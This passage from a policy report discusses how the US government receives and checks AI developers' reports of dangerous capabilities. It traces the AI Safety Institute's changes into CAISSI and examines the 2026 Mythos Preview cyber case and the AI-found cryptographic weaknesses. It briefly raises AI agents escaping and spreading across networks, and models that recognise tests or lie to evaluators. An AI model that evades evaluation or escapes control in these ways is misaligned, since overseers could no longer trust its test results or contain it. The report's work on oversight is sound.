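Such a channel would be useful if an American company's agents escaped and spread into Chinese networks. Both governments would need to act, and Beijing would want to know quickly that the spread was not a deliberate attack. The channel is much less suitable for capability reports. If Washington told Beijing that an unreleased model could break into power stations, it would reveal what was possible and give away part of the lead time the report was meant to secure. The two governments could still agree beforehand on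 what an incident notice should contain, and test the channel regularly with an invented incident.

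## Building technical expertise inside government

The lead agency that receives capability reports needs staff who can judge whether they are right. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues described an "evaluation gap", in which tests were weak and experts had not agreed on which abilities were dangerous. They assumed in their proposal that tests exist and will improve, and they asked Congress to fund the necessary expertise through the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The centre has since changed its name twice, and its budget is only $10 million a year.

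### What officials need to be able to do

Officials first have to judge whether a developer's test was sound. The fictional Larkfield report on L4 is a fair start because it describes the test conditions. An expert would still want to read some of the model's working, since a score alone can't reveal whether the model recognised the test or lied. In one of the emergencies that Wasil and colleagues invented, a model can recognise when it is being tested, and the scientists don't think they could tell if it were lying.

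Officials may then need to repeat the test. L4 wrote working attacks on 33 of 60 programs with one attempt at each. If government testers get 28, the results agree well enough, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. If they get 20, chance would do so less than 2% of the time, and they should look for a difference in the set-up, such as a missing tool, before accusing Larkfield of exaggerating. At $40 per attempt, the computing for ten attempts on all 60 programs would cost only $24,000, but people who would notice a missing tool are much harder to find.

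Some questions can only be answered with classified knowledge. Intelligence analysts might know that a foreign group already has access to hospital networks and lacks only the kind of attack L4 can write. A tester without a clearance may not be able to grade the model's answers about nuclear weapons, because the correct answers are secret.

Finally, officials have to estimate how soon others will have the same ability. Open-weight models currently match closed ones on cyber tasks in four to seven months, so if Larkfield released L4 on 20 July, an open model might match it between late November and late February. An analyst would move those dates earlier if several rivals could already carry out a training run as large as L4's (7 × 10^25 operations), and later if L4's ability depended on an unpublished method. Wasil and colleagues want the government to seek people skilled in forecasting and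 threat modelling (working out who might misuse an ability, and how) as well as technical experts.

### Three ways to get these skills

A government can test models itself, post auditors inside companies to watch their tests, or rely on outside testers and other governments. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to fund the first two.

| | Government testers | Government auditors inside companies | Outside testers or other governments |
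|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Highest: staff, computing and secure rooms | Mostly salaries; roughly $5 million a year for two people at each of six developers | Low for the government, because developers, donors or foreign taxpayers pay |
| Access | Whatever the developer agrees to, sometimes including a model without safeguards | Potentially test records, early results and staff, if a law or contract grants it | Whatever the developer agrees to; seldom any American secrets |
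| Independence | Strong from developers, weaker from politicians | May fade after years in one company's offices | Strong from the US government, variable from developers |
| Main weakness | Slow to build and easy to cut | Limited to the tests the company chooses to run | May have other priorities, or be unable to share results |

The $5 million is a rough figure that uses the $400,000 per person O'Brien and colleagues budgeted for the coordinator's staff.

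Wasil and colleagues would model the auditors on the resident inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at American nuclear power plants. An auditor who works in the building could hear about an odd result the same day instead of reading about it in a report weeks later. The commission limits inspectors to seven years at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. The limit should probably be shorter at an AI company, since seven years would cover many generations of models. But an auditor who only watches can't find an ability that the company's testers never looked for.

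Outside testers such as METR already have experience that most agencies lack, and the auditors that developers promised the White House may add more. However, a developer can restrict what outside testers publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence on automated research. An allied government's testers would reasonably protect their own country's hospitals first, even if there were no dispute over which country tests first.

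The US government needs at least a small testing team of its own, because without one it couldn't judge the work of auditors or outside testers. Auditors would be the best addition to that team for early warning, and outside testers would be the best addition for catching the government's mistakes.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and leading developers voluntarily shared details of their models with it. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published the results of joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

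The new administration was less supportive of the institute. Axios (2025) reported in February that it was a target in mass firings of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and easier to dismiss. The institute had many of them because it was little more than a year old. Its staff had also not been invited to that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

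In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Technology trade groups welcomed the change, but CIO Dive noted concerns about NIST's capacity after proposed budget cuts and the loss of key staff. CAISI continued the institute's technical work. In July, its specialists looked for new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI. CAISI also published evaluations of the Chinese DeepSeek models in September 2025 and May 2026.

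CAISI's access to American models grew too. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

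The centre has struggled, however, to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. SC Media reported that the next director, Chris Fall, left after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

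In June 2026 officials also told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources in the *Wall Street Journal*. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House in a letter to let the centre publish where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reviews had helped businesses avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

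The case for keeping results secret is reasonable for an unreleased American model but much weaker for a Chinese model that anyone can download. Yet in November the centre was still not publishing results. The administration has also declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

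By October the centre had its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They were to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

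### Independence or influence?

Critics of this arrangement fear that the White House will politicise decisions on subjects such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials may soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. ABC News contrasts AI with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the results and set national standards. Others think working near the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

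The second group has a point, because the centre had little influence from inside the Commerce Department. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the company to withdraw it in June, and that Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities. The results apparently made little difference to the decision, which depended on which advisers the president listened to. Neither the companies nor other agencies have any legal duty to listen to the centre.

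But an informal reporting line doesn't create such a duty either, and it depends on who holds the White House jobs. Cairncross was already leaving by November. The White House had also removed Burns, and the administration had stopped the centre's publications, so the critics have some grounds for their concern.

Congress could give the centre both influence and some protection. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A procedural rule stopped members from proposing more. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million. A law could also require the centre to send urgent findings directly to Congress and the lead agency, so that the White House couldn't edit them first.

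Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to another department, such as Energy, which has national security facilities and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Commerce's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with testing for danger. But a move would take up staff time and unsettle staff again, and a legal mandate would help them wherever they worked.

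### What Britain's institute has that CAISSI lacks

Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. ABC News puts the funding ratio at about eight to one. The estimates differ mainly because ABC News counts the centre's $10 million yearly allocation, while Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. By either estimate, Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year on its institute. On Transformer's figures, the institute has nearly twice as much money per employee as the American centre, which leaves more for computing and outside research.

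Both institutes depend on developers' cooperation because neither can compel a company to hand over a model. OpenAI gave both access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its hacking abilities and safeguards. The two institutes also have an agreement to share research and testing.

The difference is easier to see in their results. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from the American centre. This comparison may be a little unfair, because findings from classified American tests wouldn't appear in a public document and companies choose what to include. But a centre that can't publish has no other easy way to show what it has found.

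The British institute is also close to its government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI, and in 2025 its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. It still publishes its work, including comparisons of open and closed models, so working closely with a head of government doesn't have to prevent an institute from publishing.

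### Tests that need classified knowledge

The American centre has access to American weapons specialists, an advantage Britain can't easily provide. In November 2024 it formed a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to test models with other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Pentagon (including the NSA), Homeland Security (including CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The centre's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings.

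Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, shows how such testing can work. In 2024 the agency began examining Claude models in a classified setting to see whether they would reveal dangerous nuclear information. The two later built a filter that distinguishes harmful questions about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about topics such as reactors or medicine. Anthropic used a list of warning signs from the agency to write artificial conversations for training and testing the filter. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter had sorted 96% of these conversations correctly in early tests.

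This division of labour is good because the agency's experts could help without handing over weapon designs. But outsiders can't check whether the list covered the right dangers, and artificial conversations may be easier to sort than real ones. The same approach should work in biology, where health officials could describe worrying patterns without explaining how to make a virus more dangerous.

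A joint team also depends on each agency having people to spare. CISA, which is helping to set up the NSA's classified cyber benchmark, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. The White House has proposed cutting CISA's budget by another $700 million.

### Hiring before a crisis

Pay is the obvious obstacle to hiring. The standard federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies can pay experienced researchers several times as much. Some very good people join anyway. Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was the centre's head of AI safety in mid-2026, and Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. But the centre keeps losing directors and can't publish its work, which gives such people fewer reasons to stay.

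Agencies can fill some AI jobs through direct-hire authority, which the Office of Personnel Management granted across the government in 2023. It lets managers choose a qualified applicant quickly, without the usual ranking, but it doesn't raise the pay limit or shorten background checks.

Secondments (temporary postings from a company) avoid the pay problem but create conflicts of interest. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. A secondee with Anthropic shares might have to stay out of Anthropic's cases, and perhaps those of its rivals. Since only a handful of companies build frontier models, that could leave the secondee with little to do. Burns's removal suggests that a former employer can be a political problem too. Secondees could more safely build tests and train staff, while permanent officials judged the results. National laboratories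 and universities could lend people with fewer ties to developers.

Executive Order 14409 gave the Office of Personnel Management 60 days to expand the hiring and placement of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a programme that brings technologists into government, usually for two years. That should help agencies defend their networks, but the provision doesn't mention people who can test AI models or judge a biological finding.

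None of this can happen quickly once an alarming report arrives:

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Get more money through the normal federal budget | Often a year or more |
| Expand Tech Force hiring | 60 days under the order, before the new recruits start work |
| Hire one federal employee | About 100 days on average in 2023; less with direct hire |
| Get a top-secret clearance | About eight months in 2025 |
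| Examine a covered model before trusted partners receive it | Up to 30 days under the order |

If hiring and clearance happened one after the other, a new tester would wait about 11 months to start top-secret work. An agency that began recruiting on 8 May, the day Larkfield discovered L4's ability, would have its tester the following April, after an open model had probably caught up. A temporary clearance can shorten the wait, but it doesn't cover the most sensitive material. Someone hired through the Tech Force for two years could spend a third of that time waiting for full clearance.

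Agencies have to recruit staff and get them security clearances before an urgent report arrives. Until then, the new staff could repeat tests that developers have already completed, which would cost little and show which skills and tools the agencies still lack.

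## How reporting worked when new cyber capabilities appeared in 2026

In 2024, two years before the new cyber capabilities appeared, O'Brien and colleagues described a hypothetical case of early reporting. In it, a developer finds that its half-trained model can attack critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, CISA checks the result, and defenders use the model to repair systems before an adversary matches its capabilities a year later. Meanwhile, the developer limits what users will be able to do with the model, and policymakers require American developers to protect their models against theft.

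The story is deliberately simple. It has only one developer, which gets on well with the government, and a year is enough time to repair what matters. Two real cases in 2026 were more complicated: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April, and cryptographic weaknesses that became public in December. In both cases, the government had no coordinator for capability reports.

### What Anthropic found in April

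On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) recounts that in tests the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that a few had gone unnoticed for decades. Fortune (2026) reported that the company worried such models would make large-scale attacks more likely within the year.

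These findings came from Anthropic, which could profit from its model's reputation for being dangerous. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear, which is consistent with an older Claude model having already found hundreds of serious ones.

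Knowing whether models had improved more at finding flaws or at exploiting them would have helped anyone planning a response. Software makers need more people to check and fix flaws if models mainly get better at finding them. If models get better at exploiting flaws, users need to install fixes sooner, because attackers will need less time to turn a published fix into an attack.

### Briefings without access

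According to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), a company official said that Anthropic had briefed CISA and NIST, among others. NIST already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models, so one route for reporting was in place. It is unclear from these accounts whether the agencies were first briefed months or only days before 7 April.

An agency also needs more than a briefing to check a developer's result. In the 2024 case, CISA checks the result itself, but on 21 April Axios reported that CISA had no access to Mythos Preview, while some other agencies were using the model. A reposted news story, techyes' *Anthropic mythos preview cisa left out* (2026), names the Commerce Department and the NSA among those agencies. The NSA has the skills to test such a model, but CISA is the agency that works with power companies and hospitals.

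In June, about two months after the launch, CISA's access to the model was still "imminent," according to Defense One (2026). Open models catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks in four to seven months, so the delay took up about 30% to 50% of that time. Defense One also described a lack of parameters for using the model. Federal technology leaders had complained privately that the national cyber director's office had not adequately briefed them on how to use the model to scan for flaws.

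Other officials heard about the model's abilities late. Anthropic held sessions for agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May, a month after the launch, and briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May (Washington Technology, *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*, 2026). The chief information officers run the government's own networks and the committee members oversee its cyber defences, so a prepared contact list would have included both groups from the start.

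Politics made this harder. The White House was negotiating for access to Mythos Preview while efforts to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk continued, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The company was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. No such dispute appears in the 2024 case. A fixed reporting channel is most useful when a company and the government distrust each other, because neither has to decide whether to contact the other.

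### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did much of the coordinator's job itself. It gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia.

More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model, or about $2 million each if the first 50 or so organisations shared it equally. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’* lists the expected work, including looking for flaws in finished programs without access to their source code and staging test break-ins.

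Choosing organisations that make widely used software was efficient. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, hospitals receive the fix through an ordinary update without hearing of Mythos. But this doesn't help with specialised software, such as the program that controls a water company's pumps, when it comes from a small supplier that isn't in the programme. The approach also left a private company to decide which businesses, including one of its main rivals, got a head start.

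By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws rated high or critical. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. About one in eight of Anthropic's reports to open-source projects had led to a fix by early November. This is the clearest public count of repairs, but it excludes any that companies made to their own products. In the 2024 case, a year of repairs makes the adversary's attacks ineffective. Even allowing for uncounted repairs, the rate so far gives little reason to expect the same by April 2027.

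On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations after several weeks of work with its partners, open-source maintainers and the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that new members had to meet entry requirements. A larger group can repair more software, but each new member is another place where someone could misuse or leak access. The 2024 scheme faces the same trade-off, but the government chooses its members.

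### The government's response to Mythos

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Glasswing expanded, eight weeks after its launch. Officials had until 1 August to finish the framework for the order's voluntary review of models. That deadline was almost four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, roughly when the earliest open models might have been expected to catch up with it.

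A national security memorandum followed on 5 June. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directed defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the best models widely available to national security staff. It also directed them to help companies secure data centres and advanced AI, possibly through joint testing and technical support. The memorandum relies on cooperation, whereas policymakers in the 2024 case impose security requirements on developers. The research service also noted that the June order provided no new money, so it was unclear how the order's software-flaw clearinghouse would be funded.

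Later in June the government stopped relying on cooperation and made Anthropic withdraw two newer models for 18 days. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply. A developer that thinks a frank briefing may lead to a suspension has a reason to be less frank. No public evidence shows that Anthropic's earlier openness caused the suspension, but other companies' lawyers have probably noticed the risk.

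### Two cryptographic findings in one week

The December case began with the mathematics behind public-key cryptography, the methods that let two computers agree on a secret key over an open network and let a computer check that an update came from the software's maker. These methods rely on problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the main ones, depends on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem and often much shorter keys.

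A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody has built one, but NIST has approved post-quantum standards based on other mathematics so that organisations can switch before anyone does. One of them, ML-KEM, uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

The main events happened in this order:

- **June 2026.** President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 to speed up the switch. Agencies had until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.
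- **Summer and autumn.** Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some current cryptography while testing unreleased models, and told the government privately. They have not published the dates.
- **30 November.** Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography. This was a different finding, and concerned the new standards.
- **2 December.** The NSA told owners of the most sensitive US networks to speed up the switch immediately. The NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office also issued a calmer joint statement. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the call to switch.
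- **3 December.** Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery. The *Financial Times* connected the American warning with the two AI companies, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, recounts.
- **5 December.** Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their discoveries in a joint statement, which the White House shared.

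On Wednesday, two days after people read that AI had cast doubt on the new encryption standards, the government told them to adopt those standards as fast as possible. Matishak and Martin reported that it was unclear that day whether the NSA was referring to Monday's research. The NCSC cleared this up on Thursday, and the companies did so on Saturday.

Anthropic had handled the lattice research much more openly. It showed the results to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, before publishing them. Other experts could then read the papers and explain that the attack wasn't practical. On 2 December the NCSC advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Openness was safe here because the attack had no immediate use, so this case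 doesn't show that the companies should have published the other weaknesses too.

### Why the American warnings seemed to conflict

In its own notice on 2 December, the NSA described the discoveries and quantum computing together as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). In the joint statement on the NSA website, the NSA and its two partners wrote that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

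Both can be true. The NSA was addressing people who run classified systems, and spies can copy encrypted messages today and read them years later. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows when this becomes a problem:

x + y > z

Here x is how many years the information must stay secret, y is how many years the upgrade takes, and z is how many years will pass before someone can break the old encryption. Suppose a hospital needs to protect its records for 10 years and finishes upgrading at the end of 2030, about four years from now. Then x + y = 14, so the records it sends just before then are safe only if nobody can break the old encryption until the end of 2040. For a shop that needs to protect a card payment for a few minutes, almost all of the risk depends on y.

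A software fix protects everything on a machine from the moment someone installs it, but new encryption doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already copied, so even a very early report can't make those messages secure again.

The agencies could have explained this in a paragraph, but they didn't, so many people had to guess how worried to be. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

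Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged in response, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending*. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve cryptography to prove that an owner authorised a payment, and neither the government nor the companies had said whether the weaknesses affected it. On 5 December, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to almost $44,700 but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief. Other news may also have moved the price that week.

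The British briefing was more useful because listeners could learn who might use the encryption weakness, who was already protected and how long there was to act, and none of this would help an attacker. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wouldn't name the affected algorithms either. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and said people shouldn't worry about their bank accounts. Whitehouse added that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that Britain's end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems had not changed.

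An agreed ranking system would not necessarily have done better. The hypothetical decision tree for capability reports measures harm by how many people one successful misuse could kill. Breaking encryption might expose state secrets or empty bank accounts without killing anyone, so the tree would give such an attack the lowest ranking, Track, if only experts could carry it out. Any real standard would also need to measure economic and intelligence damage.

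### What the secrecy protected

There were good reasons to withhold the details. Naming the algorithm would have shown every government and criminal group with a strong model where to look. Two companies had separately found weaknesses within months, so others could probably do the same. In their statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their best models and increased safeguards against using their models to develop new attacks.

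This secrecy made work harder for the people who have to replace the cryptography. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library for Go, had to infer from the NSA's list of unsuitable algorithms that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a word that cryptographers also use for attacks that are far from practical. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

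None of these suggestions is confirmed. But if Valsorda could draw conclusions from a public list, foreign intelligence services could too, so keeping the algorithm secret probably delayed them less than officials hoped. The method was still worth protecting, because developing an attack takes much more than knowing which algorithm to target.

NIST, which writes the civilian standards, said little beyond a short statement late on 3 December. It expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old ones, but named no algorithms. Soghoian understands that outside experts who knew more had promised to keep it secret and risked being cut off if they spoke. Soghoian also worries that panic will cause a rushed upgrade without years of testing, which could take important systems offline. A vague warning can therefore do harm even if it persuades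 people to do the right thing.

The NSA has a conflict of interest because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. If it had already known about the weaknesses, it would have had a reason to keep them secret. Soghoian raises this possibility without offering evidence, and adds that the government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws probably doesn't cover attacks on the underlying mathematics. A company that reports only to the NSA can't be sure the agency will put defence first. Sending the same report to NIST or another civilian body would reduce that risk.

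### The talks since the summer

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the months before December, based on unnamed sources. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

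This alarmed the NSA, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company agreed to the pause. The NSA then published its warning sooner than even the companies expected, although they say they consult the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei describes this as "like a secret regulatory regime". The June order officially creates no licence or permit. If the account is right, the government has more practical control over releases than its published rules suggest, and outsiders have no way to judge how it uses that control.

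If the talks began in the summer, between two and five months passed before the public warning. The companies may have found the weaknesses after the talks began. They say they reported them "promptly" but are withholding the "exact discovery timelines", so outsiders cannot tell whether reporting took a day or two months, or whether it would have met the one-week deadline that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2024. An adversary would probably have learned little from a rough date, since the companies have already said they made the discoveries in recent months.

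Outsiders also don't know how much computing an attack would need, which is the most important fact for estimating how long defenders have. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, writes that nobody has said publicly whether the discoveries only weaken some mathematical assumptions or break the algorithms completely. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. That suggests they take the risk seriously, though large technology companies can upgrade much faster than hospitals.

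### How events compared with the plan

| Step in the 2024 case | Mythos Preview | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer finds the capability | Prepared: the company's own tests | Prepared: both companies test cryptographic skill before release |
| It reports to a coordinator | Mostly improvised: Anthropic chose whom to brief, though NIST had a testing agreement | Partly prepared: the NSA and the testing centre were obvious contacts by then |
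| The lead agency checks the result | Improvised: CISA had a briefing but no model for about two months | Mostly prepared: the NSA has its own cryptographers |
| The developer limits access | Improvised: Anthropic withheld the model and picked partners | Improvised: the companies restricted the findings, and the government asked for a pause |
| Defenders make repairs | Mixed: a new programme, but established ways to report software flaws | Prepared: replacement standards and a timetable existed |
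| Officials inform allies and the public | Not part of the invented case; Anthropic made the announcement | Not part of the invented case; a classified channel to Britain worked, the public warning did not |

Defenders had the most help in the cryptography case, for reasons that had little to do with AI policy. Cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers, so approved replacements were ready when a different threat to the same algorithms appeared. In the Mythos case, partners had to find and repair thousands of separate flaws, and many of the people responsible for the repairs were volunteers.

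The government's handling of reports also seems to have improved between April and December. By the summer the companies were talking to the NSA and the testing centre, and by 2 December CISA was signing statements instead of waiting for access. Some of the improvement may be due to the subject, since the NSA is the natural agency to call about codes.

The last row of the table shows the clearest failure. In the invented case, the attacks fail and the public never needs a warning. In December, however, the secret was already leaking through rumours and a newspaper, and millions of organisations had to act. Caputo and colleagues describe the coordinated statements of 5 December as an attempt to avoid a repeat of that week's earlier chaos. One anonymous official told them that "the world is not ending". Officials and companies could have agreed on a statement of that kind in the autumn and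 published it with the NSA's notice.

### Success, or luck?

Supporters of voluntary disclosure can point to both cases. No federal law required developers to tell the government about dangerous findings in their unreleased models, limit access to those models or help defenders, but they did all three. The Bloomberg editorial on Mythos called this the kind of public-spirited process one hopes for. VandeHei compares the NSA's role to secret regulation but considers the government's approach to encryption smart and proactive. The companies also kept the cryptographic findings secret for months, which is hard to do if many officials have to read a formal report.

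But both cases depended on the same small group of companies. Anthropic decided who would get Mythos Preview and could have sold it to anyone. In the cryptography case, the government asked for a pause it apparently could not verify. Both outcomes would be less likely with a developer that was short of money, on worse terms with Washington or based in another country. Anthropic and OpenAI warned in their December statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

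These cases also can't show how often voluntary reporting works, because the public only hears about developers that reported. Another company could have found a similar weakness last summer and told nobody. Two companies independently found weaknesses within the same few months, which makes this more likely. Current federal law would not require such a company to report what it found.
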